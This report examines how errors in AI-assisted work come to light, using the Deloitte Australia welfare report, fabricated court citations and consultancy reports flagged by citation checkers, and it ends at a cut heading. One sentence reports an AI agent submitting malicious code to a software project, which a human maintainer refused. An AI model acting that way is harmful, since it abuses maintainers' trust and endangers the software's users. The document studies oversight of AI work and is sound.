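# How far human review of AI work depends on what the reviewer happens to know

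## What does it mean to catch an error by chance knowledge?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to draft reports, software or legal documents usually have a person review the result. The reviewer may follow a fixed procedure, such as opening every cited source, or may read the work and object to whatever looks wrong. A reviewer who only reads the work depends heavily on what they already know. Someone who once handled the original contract will notice that an AI-written summary gives the wrong date, while an equally careful colleague misses it. *Incidental knowledge* is what a reviewer happens to know already and that no step of the review required or supplied. An *incidental catch* is an error found through such knowledge that another competent reviewer following the same procedure could well have missed.

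No known dataset records how each error in AI-assisted work was found, so nobody can say what share were caught through chance knowledge. Individual cases show how such a catch happens. One from Australia in 2025 is unusually well documented because two government departments have since released much of the correspondence.

### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that suspend or cut welfare payments when jobseekers miss their obligations. The department wanted to know whether the software followed the law and the department's own policy. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. It was 237 pages long and cost A$440,000, or about US$290,000 (Associated Press, 2025). The department published it on 14 August (press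 accounts give July, the month on the cover). The department's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) accompanied the release and promised to act on the recommendations "as a priority".

Deloitte's staff had used generative AI near the end of the job. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, the firm said its team had given AI tools a source list and draft citations, and told the tools to complete and format them to a style guide. The team also had a tool shorten a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about automated welfare debts. Deloitte said its staff reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. Some weeks later, its chief executive conceded in a letter of apology that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025).

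The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had also looked at the document. Its emails show that on 1 July, three days before delivery, staff sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting faults, nine about broken links in footnotes and three about page numbers. The report also cited several sources that did not exist, but the list included none of them.

One of these was a book, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, whose subtitle described it as a study of Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The citation listed Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the University of Sydney, as its author. It gave a real publisher, a year and page numbers, but no link. Six footnotes in the final report cited the book. It had already appeared in the second footnote of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement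 of Assurance* (2025), a companion document from June.

Karp (2025) reported in the Australian Financial Review article *How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors* that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, noticed the reference while exchanging messages with a friend about the report. Rudge told the Associated Press that he knew instantly the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of it and the title sounded preposterous. Not having heard of the book was evidence for Rudge because he would have expected to know it. Someone outside the field has never heard of most books on welfare law, so they could infer nothing from not recognizing this one.

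In a press enquiry of 22 August, found in papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist wrote that Crawford had confirmed that neither the book nor a second one the report credited to her existed. The journalist also listed an article by Carolyn Adams that appeared not to exist, and an article by Terry Carney that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title to support a point Carney's actual argument seemed to oppose. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist raised the *Amato* case. The report quoted a judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs, and the case number it gave belonged to an unrelated migration dispute. Rudge, who counted up to 20 errors himself, thought the false quotation was worse than the nonexistent books because the government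 was relying on the report for an account of its legal position.

On 8 September the department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, which was less than a quarter of the total, and Deloitte agreed. The department asked partly because of the report's quality and partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. On 3 October the department published a revised version with the same recommendations. This version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*.

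It is not obvious how the errors would have been found without Rudge. Deloitte had finished its review, and the department had accepted the report, published it and begun to act on it. Nothing in the correspondence suggests that anyone planned to go back to the footnotes. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), even the finance department, which oversees such contracts, learned of the errors from the press. Someone else, most likely Crawford herself, might have spotted the book in time, but that too would have been luck, because one of a fairly small circle of people would have had to open a long report on a benefits system and read the notes. The checks that followed did not need such a person, since anyone can write to a supposed author or look for paragraph 25 in a set of court orders.

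### Four ways an error comes to light

Chance knowledge is one of four ways an error comes to light. The others are a visible inconsistency in the work, a systematic check, and later harm or failure. The Deloitte papers contain examples of nearly all four.

A visible inconsistency is one that an attentive reader can spot without outside knowledge. Footnote 1 of the final report credited a Senate report on employment services to the Education and Employment committee, while footnote 39 credited the same report to the Community Affairs committee. The text attributed the invented quotation to a "Justice Davis", but a footnote to the same case spelled the name Davies. The web address in footnote 133 ended in repeated fragments of the department's own domain name. Faulty arithmetic can also be a visible inconsistency if the figures are on the page for the reader to add up again. *WA seeks Deloitte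 refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) described wrong sums alongside fake references in another Deloitte report. Someone still has to look at both places and compare them, which takes considerable effort in a 237-page document.

A *systematic check* is a planned step that would expose a given kind of error whoever carried it out. The department's test of the links in July was one, and it worked because anyone who tried a dead link would see that it failed, but it could not test a book citation without a link. A later check was much broader. The department's released papers include an anonymous spreadsheet in which a checker went through the references one at a time and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required". The checker could find no such work for about twenty entries in the final report, several of which repeated the same title. These entries included papers credited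 to Björn Regnell, Kieron O'Hara and Roger Brownsword, none of whom the first press enquiry had mentioned. Failing to find a document does not prove that nobody ever wrote it, particularly with old government factsheets. But the checker could flag these entries just by following an instruction to look each one up, without any knowledge of welfare law.

The spreadsheet also shows how narrow a systematic check can be. Deloitte's June statement placed one of Carney's articles in the *Monash University Law Review*, and the final report placed an article with the same title and year in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. The checker marked both "Accurate". For the revised report of October, Deloitte checked the references by hand and without AI, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors in that version, and two academics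 questioned what their real publications had to do with the claims that now cited them. Checking that a work exists does not establish that it supports the sentence citing it. The page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026.

The remaining way to discover an error is through the harm or failure it causes. A payment stops when it should not have, a program crashes, or a court rejects a filing, and someone traces the problem back to its source. This doesn't require an alert reader, but by then someone else has been harmed. The false references were caught before that stage, but the problems in the welfare software that Deloitte was reviewing were not. The department commissioned the review after finding that the software had departed from the law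 in ways that had already affected people's payments.

One case can mix these routes, as Rudge's did. Incidental knowledge exposed the false book. That made people suspicious, and their deliberate checking then exposed the missing paragraphs in the court orders. The discovery of Rudge's 20 or so errors is therefore better described as one incidental catch, perhaps a few, followed by a search that any competent person could have done given a reason to start, than as 20 incidental catches. Anyone estimating how often reviewers rely on luck has to record, for each error, what first raised suspicion separately from what confirmed it.

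### A simple model

An incidental catch requires three things of a reviewer. They must know the fact that exposes the error, they must connect that fact with what is in front of them, and they must do something about it. In symbols:

P(incidental catch) = P(knows) × P(notices, given knows) × P(acts, given notices)

Rudge knew the literature on welfare law well enough that an unfamiliar title stood out to him. He noticed it in a footnote, where many readers never look. He then took the matter to the press, though he could have dismissed it as somebody else's sloppy referencing.

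As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of potential reviewers of a document know the relevant fact, half of those would notice that the document conflicts with it, and 80 per cent of those who noticed would raise it. The probability that a review catches the error this way is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, or about one in eight. The result is small even though no single step is very unlikely. This figure is not the review's *catch rate*, the share of the errors present that a reviewer or procedure finds, because the same review may also find errors through visible inconsistencies and systematic checks.

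The formula is an aid to thought, not an empirical law. It correctly multiplies the chances of three things happening in turn, but it treats each factor as a fixed number, when all of them vary with the person, the error and the time of day. It is useful mainly for showing where an improvement could come from. If every reviewer who knew the fact also noticed the clash, the result would double to 0.24. It could never pass 0.3, however attentive and outspoken the reviewers became, because the other 70 per cent don't know the fact.

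Adding reviewers helps less when they all know the same things. Five reviewers whose knowledge, attention and willingness to speak up were all independent would catch the error with probability 1 − 0.88⁵, about 0.47. If the five instead come from one team with one background, either all of them know the fact or none does. Each reviewer who knows it has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of catching the error, so the joint probability is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6⁵), about 0.28. Adding more reviewers from that team still cannot raise the probability above 0.3, the chance that the team knows the fact. Publication probably helped in the Deloitte case because it brought in readers from outside the two organisations, whose backgrounds differed from those of the people who had approved the text.

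Several established terms describe what influences these factors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a reviewer assumes a citation is sound because the tool returned it complete and in the right style. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system that is usually right. For example, a reviewer who has found many footnotes to be correct may stop checking them, which is fairly sensible but lets a later error through. *Vigilance* is sustained attention to infrequent, unpredictable signals, such as a handful of false references among well over a hundred. These three mainly affect whether a reviewer who has the relevant knowledge will notice the error. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to help people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided, such as having a second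 AI system point out flaws. It also affects the first factor, because it is meant to supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks.

### Telling luck from procedure

A reviewer catches an error by chance knowledge, rather than by procedure, if an equally competent person with different background knowledge would have missed it in the same review. Such a person would have found the broken links but very probably not the false book. People at Deloitte and at the department had handled the document before Rudge saw it, and the book was still there, which is close to a natural test. Whether another reviewer would have found the invented court quotation depends on what the review required. A reviewer told to open every judgment would have found it whatever they knew about *Amato*, but one told to read the report for sense would have needed to remember the case.

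"Competent" needs a careful definition, because under a loose one the same catch could count as either chance or competence. If competence in reviewing a report on welfare law includes knowing every book in the field, Rudge was merely competent and everyone before him fell short. That standard is too high for a civil servant checking a consultant's draft, and it would make every missed error negligence in hindsight. A more reasonable standard includes the skills the task plainly requires, such as finding a judgment or searching a publisher's catalogue, but not particular facts that nobody told the reviewer to know.

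An organisation can deliberately make catching an error depend less on chance. If the department had sent the draft to a scholar of welfare law and asked for an opinion on the sources, knowledge like Rudge's would have been part of the procedure. Chance would still have played a part, though a much smaller one, because specialists do not know every title either. An instruction to find a copy of each cited work would have exposed the false book even to a reviewer who had never heard of Crawford.

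## How do errors in AI-assisted work come to light?

The nonexistent book cited in the Deloitte report came to light because one reader happened to know the field. To judge whether that is typical, we need to know who found the errors in other cases, how they found them, and how long the errors had been in circulation. Courts have left the fullest accounts, because judges explain their decisions in writing and almost every brief has an opponent who would benefit from finding fault with it.

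### A brief with 21 false quotations

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over pay and commissions. She lost without a trial and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and ran the enhanced versions through other AI tools to check for errors. He did not read those versions before filing them. The California Court of Appeal found in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief were fabricated, and that the reply brief contained many more fabrications.

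A few of the cited cases did not exist, but most were real, so the brief looked sounder than it was. It quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics". That opinion is about whether a real estate broker should pay his clients' legal fees, and the words "frivolous" and "tactics" do not appear in it. The brief also relied on *Schimmel v. Levin* for a rule about repeated requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but *Schimmel* does not mention summary judgment.

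Mostafavi, his AI checkers and the property owners' lawyers all missed the fabricated quotations. The owners' lawyers answered Noland's arguments on their merits, and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain why it should not punish him. The judges had found the fabrications by reading the cited cases, and wrote that Mostafavi would have discovered the problem, "as we did", if he had read the cases too. Reading them took time but no unusual knowledge of employment law, since anyone who searched *Heckert* for the word "frivolous" would have seen that something was wrong.

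The court ordered Mostafavi to pay it $10,000. The owners asked for their legal fees as well, and the court refused. It accepted that such an award would be appropriate in some cases, but these lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications. (They had not filed a statement of their costs either, so the refusal also had a more ordinary ground.)

The owners' lawyers missed 21 false quotations in a brief they were paid to rebut, probably because they did not need to find them. The judges thought the appeal had no merit, and the owners won it on the law. A lawyer who can defeat an argument without reading the cases it cites has little reason to read them.

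### Whose job is it to notice?

According to LawSites, *Noland* may have been the first ruling to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's false citations. Before generative AI, a lawyer could fairly safely assume that a case cited by the other side existed. Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, said in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* that lawyers may have double-checked an opponent's citation only if it "seemed off or questionable" or went beyond a routine point. A lawyer with that habit will catch a false citation only if they know enough for it to look odd.

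Judges have begun to ask lawyers to check each other's citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, Judge Laurie Miller discovered after a hearing that one side had cited nonexistent cases. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed them. Miller did not punish him, but wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that lawyers should carry out "a basic cite-check" of each other's cases. According to her explanation, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), the court found the problem when it looked up the key cases to read them and decide whether it agreed with the lawyers' readings. It had not used citation-checking software.

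Few rulings describe the method so exactly, but checking only the key cases would miss a false citation on a minor point. Some fakes do appear on minor points. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 immigration case, the petitioner's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and a made-up quotation in the section on the standard of review. That section tells the appeal court how closely to examine the earlier decision, and lawyers often reuse it from brief to brief. The lawyer denied using AI and thought she had pasted the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the other side's failure to notice the fakes "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

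While preparing for a New York appeal hearing in *Landberg v. City of New York*, the court noticed at least three cited cases that appeared to be fictitious and ten more that misrepresented the law, according to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. At the hearing, the judges questioned two lawyers who had missed these errors by an opponent. One said he had not noticed that the legal principle was wrong. The other, who represented the city, said she had read all the briefs but had not focused on that part "because it was not our issue". Both were presumably competent to find the errors, but they had been reading for something else.

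In a California dispute over custody of a pet dog, the lawyer for Leslie Ann Munoz cited two fake cases in a letter to the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Torres's lawyer copied the cases into a draft order for the court, and the trial judge signed it. No one objected until the appeal, after two lawyers and a judge had handled the citations. Torres then argued that the judge had been wrong to rely on fictitious law. The appeal court agreed, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own side had drafted the order.

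None of these rulings creates a firm duty to check an opponent's citations. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, conclude that the federal rule on false filings would not support punishing a lawyer merely for missing an opponent's fake citations. Wilkinson calls sanctions against lawyers whose own filings are accurate "somewhat of a slippery slope". The Volokh Conspiracy's author at first thought that lawyers need not check everything, because many citations support uncontroversial points and clients pay for the time. He still doubts that a court would sanction a lawyer for not checking, but now advises running software over the opponent's filings, since judges get annoyed with lawyers who don't. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, takes the stricter view that representing a client properly already includes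 reading the cases an opponent relies on.

If courts settled on a duty to look up every citation, the check would become systematic. At present, whether a brief gets this check may depend on the opponent.

### When the other side does look

Opponents catch many of these errors. Barago (2026) collects several examples in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a New York bankruptcy court that one of its emergency motions contained citation errors. The firm had policies and training on AI, but its staff had not followed them. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had alerted Sullivan & Cromwell, which then conducted a thorough review and found errors in other past filings. As in the Deloitte case, one discovery led to a deliberate search, though here the people who made the mistakes did the searching.

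Courts have begun to award money to those who find AI-generated errors in another party's filings. In *Williams v. Honl* the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered one side's lawyers to pay just over $8,000 after their opponents identified several such errors. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.* a lawyer for a co-defendant sent Affable's lawyer a detailed list of false citations and asked for a correction. When none was made, the co-defendant's lawyer told the judge, who eventually entered judgment against Affable. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge, apparently in the same case, later awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, by contrast, a defendant who joined in only after others had pointed out the fake citations was awarded nothing.

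Payment gives opponents a reason to check citations even when none looks suspicious, but Barago's examples do not show how often opponents check for that reason. They record who reported the errors and what the court did next, but not whether the lawyer routinely looked up every citation or stopped at one unfamiliar case in a field they knew well. Only the second would be an incidental catch, yet a court order would probably say in both cases that counsel "identified" the errors.

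### The largest collection of cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of such rulings, the AI Hallucination Cases database. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for false material that an AI system presents as fact.) He started it in 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

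In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) shows a similar pattern in Britain. Of its 100 entries, which include suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, 64 per cent involve people without a lawyer, 18 per cent involve lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

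The flow of new cases seems to be slowing. Robert gives Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with only 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, and thinks the total is not large "all things considered". He may well be right about the models, but the remaining errors could also be harder to detect. A search is enough to expose a nonexistent case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about these errors because they are no longer surprised by them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and reported that the number was growing from year to year. Yearly growth is compatible with a decline within 2026, but neither count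 shows how many faulty filings nobody ever challenged.

For each case, the database lists the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool if known, the kind of false material, the outcome and any penalty. It does not record who noticed the error or how. Someone could read all 2,334 decisions to add that information, but many would not contain it. No other known dataset of such errors records it.

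In one entry on Charlotin's list, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal judge in Kansas warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained false material. Charlotin then ran the brief through PelAIkan, an automated reference checker that he built and offers to demonstrate, and it identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. The judge's suspicion was enough to put the case on the list. Without it, Charlotin would have had no particular reason to test the brief, and briefs that nobody suspects are not listed.

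### Consultancy reports and a company that went looking

No opposing party checks a consultancy report, and few of its readers, who are clients, journalists and people in the trade, have a reason to check the notes. In 2026 three of the largest accounting and consulting firms nevertheless had to answer for false references in reports they had published to promote their expertise. In each case, the false references were discovered by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and a citation checker called Hallucination Check.

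EY Canada released a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty programmes. According to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, GPTZero found that 16 of its 27 sources were invented, misattributed or linked to broken pages. Almost all the web addresses in the table of sources failed, so a reader could have found the problem by clicking a few. The report was also visibly inconsistent, giving $200 billion as both the value of the worldwide market for loyalty programmes and the value of the points customers had not claimed. EY removed the report and said it had not been produced for any client.

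KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes how an automated search brought the report to GPTZero's attention, after which an expert assessed its 45 citations. Only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had a paraphrased title or some invented component, and the remaining 12 were too vague for the software or the expert to match with a source.

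Those figures make the report look bad partly because GPTZero counts a reworded title as an error. GPTZero's expert also assessed whether the sources supported the claims, which a reader might care about more. Of the 33 citations that could be matched to a source, 12 supported the claim, 7 supported it in part and 14 did not. The two tests often gave different results. Of the five citations that passed as accurate, only one fully supported its claim, while eleven with a faulty title or author led to a source that did. One citation that failed the second test was a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway. KPMG had apparently used it as evidence that the railway's AI agents recommended trips and predicted disruptions, but the release did not mention AI. Another source did describe "agents" at a Dutch telecoms company, but they were human.

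According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service all disputed what KPMG had written about their use of AI when they spoke to the Financial Times. Any of their technical staff could have spotted the errors on sight. As far as the public accounts show, nobody used that knowledge to challenge the report until around the time of the investigation. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had meanwhile repeated claims from it. In the simple model of an incidental catch, P(knows) was close to 1 for a UBS employee reading about UBS, but that employee first had to come across the passage.

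The third firm was PwC. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026) describes invented citations and unverifiable claims in four reports from its Middle East business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* dates the reports to between 2024 and 2026.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in publicising these errors. Its article on KPMG ends by inviting readers to try its citation checker, and finding errors at a famous firm helps advertise it. GPTZero also has no reason to publicise the reports in which it finds nothing wrong, so its investigations cannot show how common false references are in consultancy work. The individual findings are better supported. The Financial Times verified those on PwC, according to International Accounting Bulletin, and the objections from UBS and the other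 organisations confirm that KPMG's report made false claims. EY and KPMG both withdrew their reports.

The table lists these cases alongside the Deloitte report for the Australian government. The dates for KPMG come from the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. The date for EY is an estimate based on the order of events in press reports.

| Report | Published | Errors raised | Time in circulation | How they were found |
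|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | 14 August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 8 days | A reader who knew the field |
| EY Canada | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | About 4 to 8 months | Deliberate check of sources |
| KPMG | 28 October 2025 | 12 June 2026 | About 7½ months | Deliberate check of sources |
| PwC Middle East (four reports) | 2024 to 2026 | July 2026 | At least 18 months for the oldest | Deliberate check of sources |

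For EY and KPMG, the time in circulation is also roughly the time from publication to withdrawal.

The chance catch was by far the fastest, but this does not show that relying on well-informed readers is faster than deliberate checking. The other cases took months because nobody was checking. GPTZero could have run the same check on the day each report came out, and the firms could have run it the day before. During those months, any reader with relevant knowledge could have made the kind of catch Chris Rudge made in Australia, but if anyone did notice something, it did not lead to a withdrawal. Another Deloitte report, delivered to the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador in May 2025, had been out for about six months when Fortune (2025) covered the false research in it that November.

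### Research and software

A reviewer's chance knowledge ought to help in checking scientific papers, because journals and conferences choose reviewers who work in the field. A specialist may well recognise that a paper credited to a colleague does not exist. GPTZero tested this indirectly by scanning papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero staff then verified every flagged citation by hand. Some of the false references cited a real paper but added as many as five authors who did not exist. A reviewer who knew the paper might miss such an error because the title was familiar.

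Reviewers also have little time to check reference lists. The main research track at NeurIPS received 12,343 valid submissions in 2023, 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. Even thousands of volunteer reviewers would struggle to check the references in that many papers, and peer review does not normally require it.

Errors that people stop before release leave much less evidence. In science, one known example is a false reference that the researcher Maxim Topaz nearly published. In software, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that a human maintainer, who decides what goes into a project, had refused malicious code from an AI agent. Such near misses become public only if somebody chooses to describe them. A November 2026 study of X-ray experiments run by teams of people and AI agents provides a more useful kind of record, because it logged who introduced each error and who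 caught it. Such a log includes the small corrections that nobody would think to report.

### Why the known cases cannot give a percentage

Most of the discoveries described here came from someone looking up a source, and only the Deloitte case clearly began with something a person happened to know. Such knowledge may still account for a larger share of the errors caught than these cases suggest, because the cases became known for reasons that have little to do with how common each way of catching errors is.

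Suppose that chance knowledge exposes a share *L* of all the errors in some body of work, that other routes expose a share *S*, and that nobody finds the rest. Let *r*ₗ be the probability that a catch by chance knowledge becomes public, and *r*ₛ the same probability for the other catches. The share of *publicly known* catches that came from chance knowledge is then

*L r*ₗ / (*L r*ₗ + *S r*ₛ).

Suppose that, of 1,000 errors, chance knowledge exposes 100 and other routes expose 300, so chance knowledge accounts for 25 per cent of catches. If one in five of the chance catches is reported, because a professor who spots an imaginary book makes a good story, but only one in fifty of the others is, the public hears of 20 chance catches and 6 others. Chance knowledge would then seem to account for 77 per cent. If the reporting rates were reversed, the public would hear of 2 chance catches and 60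 others, and the apparent share would fall to about 3 per cent, although the errors and catches were the same. The 600 undiscovered errors don't affect either percentage, so published cases can't show how many there are.

Some sources probably overstate the role of chance knowledge and others understate it. Newspapers favour striking catches. Court records may miss errors caught through chance knowledge, because a lawyer who recognises a fake case in a colleague's draft deletes it before a judge sees it. GPTZero finds errors with software and publishes them, so a collection that relies on its work will consist largely of deliberate checks. The apparent importance of chance knowledge therefore depends on which cases are counted, from hardly any in the consultancy cases of 2026 to nearly everything in the Deloitte Australia case.

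Even when a case becomes public, the record often omits what prompted someone to check the citation, which is the detail needed to classify the case. According to the *Nuvola* ruling, the judge was looking up the key cases anyway, but most accounts begin after somebody already has a reason to doubt the citation. Unless the judge says so, a later reader can't tell whether the judge opened a case because it was next on the list or because the name was unfamiliar after twenty years in the field.

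## When does what a reviewer knows expose an error, and when does it not?

Published cases cannot show how often reviewers fail to use what they know, because nobody writes up the errors that readers miss. Researchers can measure this in experiments by planting a false statement in a text and also testing whether the reader knows the truth. Other experiments show what happens when an AI disputes something a person has got right. Together, these experiments give rough values for parts of the simple model, in which a reviewer must know the relevant fact, notice that the work conflicts with it, and act.

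### What reviewers know

Reviewers know famous facts better than obscure ones. Knowing the real sources on a subject also helps a reviewer notice an invented one. Chris Rudge suspected the nonexistent book in the Deloitte report because he expected to know any real book on that subject. The more of the real titles a reader would recognise, the more suspicious an unfamiliar one should make them.

As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 references are fake, and that a specialist would recognise 95 per cent of the 950 real ones. The specialist then finds about 98 references unfamiliar, the 50 fakes and about 48 real works, so an unfamiliar reference has a 51 per cent chance of being fake. An outsider who would recognise only 5 per cent of the real works finds about 950 references unfamiliar, and each has a 5.2 per cent chance of being fake, hardly more than the 5 per cent chance for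 any reference in the list. The specialist's advantage shrinks quickly when the works are minor. If they would recognise only half of the real references, an unfamiliar one has less than a 10 per cent chance of being fake, and most busy people would let it pass. Newer AI models tend to cite less-known court cases than older ones did, so memory may help lawyers less than it used to.

Reviewers can work out some details that are too obscure to remember. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 discuss whether a billiard ball is smoother than a model of the Earth of the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly gave wrong heights for Mount Everest on this model, such as 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm. Hardly anyone knows the right figure, but anyone can calculate it from the height of Everest and the widths of the Earth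 and the ball.

People have gaps even in their general knowledge. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, asked people 40 trivia questions, such as which biblical figure took two animals of each kind onto the ark. German students answered 70 per cent correctly, and Americans recruited online answered 73 per cent of a similar set correctly. The simple model's figure of 30 per cent for knowing a specialised fact does not seem pessimistic by comparison.

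An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because there is nothing on the page to recognise. Suppose an AI-written summary of a contract leaves out a clause that lets the supplier raise prices. A reviewer who once read the contract would probably object if the summary misdescribed that clause, since the error would remind them of what it actually said. If the summary omits the clause, the reviewer has to remember it unprompted. Speckmann and Unkelbach allow for the same difference when they test knowledge, noting that people may recognise that a name is wrong without being able to produce the right one. A list of clauses that every summary must cover would remove the difficulty, because the reviewer could look for each one.

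Knowledge also doesn't help when the reviewer shares a misconception with the AI, because the false sentence will look right to them. In *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016) argue that people acquire false beliefs, such as the one in the title, through the same processes that normally give them accurate knowledge. The chapter *Believing Things That Are Not True* (2017) points out that textbooks contain errors too. AI models learn largely from what people have written, so they probably pick up some of the same misconceptions.

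Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The researchers chose hard questions for their quiz, so the rate would be far lower on ordinary ones. The quiz had 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19 per cent of students said so in a trial run. A worksheet with the wrong answer would have looked right to the other 81 per cent. A reviewer who feels sure may therefore change a correct answer to a wrong one.

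### Does using AI erode what people know?

If people lose knowledge or skill because an AI does the work for them, they will catch fewer of its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera passes. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

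In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

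In this observational study, the researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, the season and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. For example, if doctors tended to use the software on patients they thought were more likely to have growths, they would have found fewer adenomas in the remaining examinations even if their skill had not changed. The review's literature search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

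A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a somewhat different measure. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved with the software, from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but it was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

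The two results conflict less than they seem to, because their confidence intervals overlap. In the Norwegian trial, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the AI phase as before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A modest decline would fit both. The software also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may have depended on it little. The Norwegian comparison was planned in advance and covered more examinations, but neither study randomised the order of the phases.

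Seeing a polyp is a visual skill, so neither study shows whether a lawyer who drafts with AI forgets case law. Neither study could detect whether beginners fail to acquire the knowledge at all, which might also happen. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, with better later results among trainees who had learned with the software, but it compared only six doctors. It is too early to say that using AI erodes what reviewers know. If it does, reviewers may not realize it, because people are rarely aware that they are missing things they used to notice.

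### Knowing without noticing

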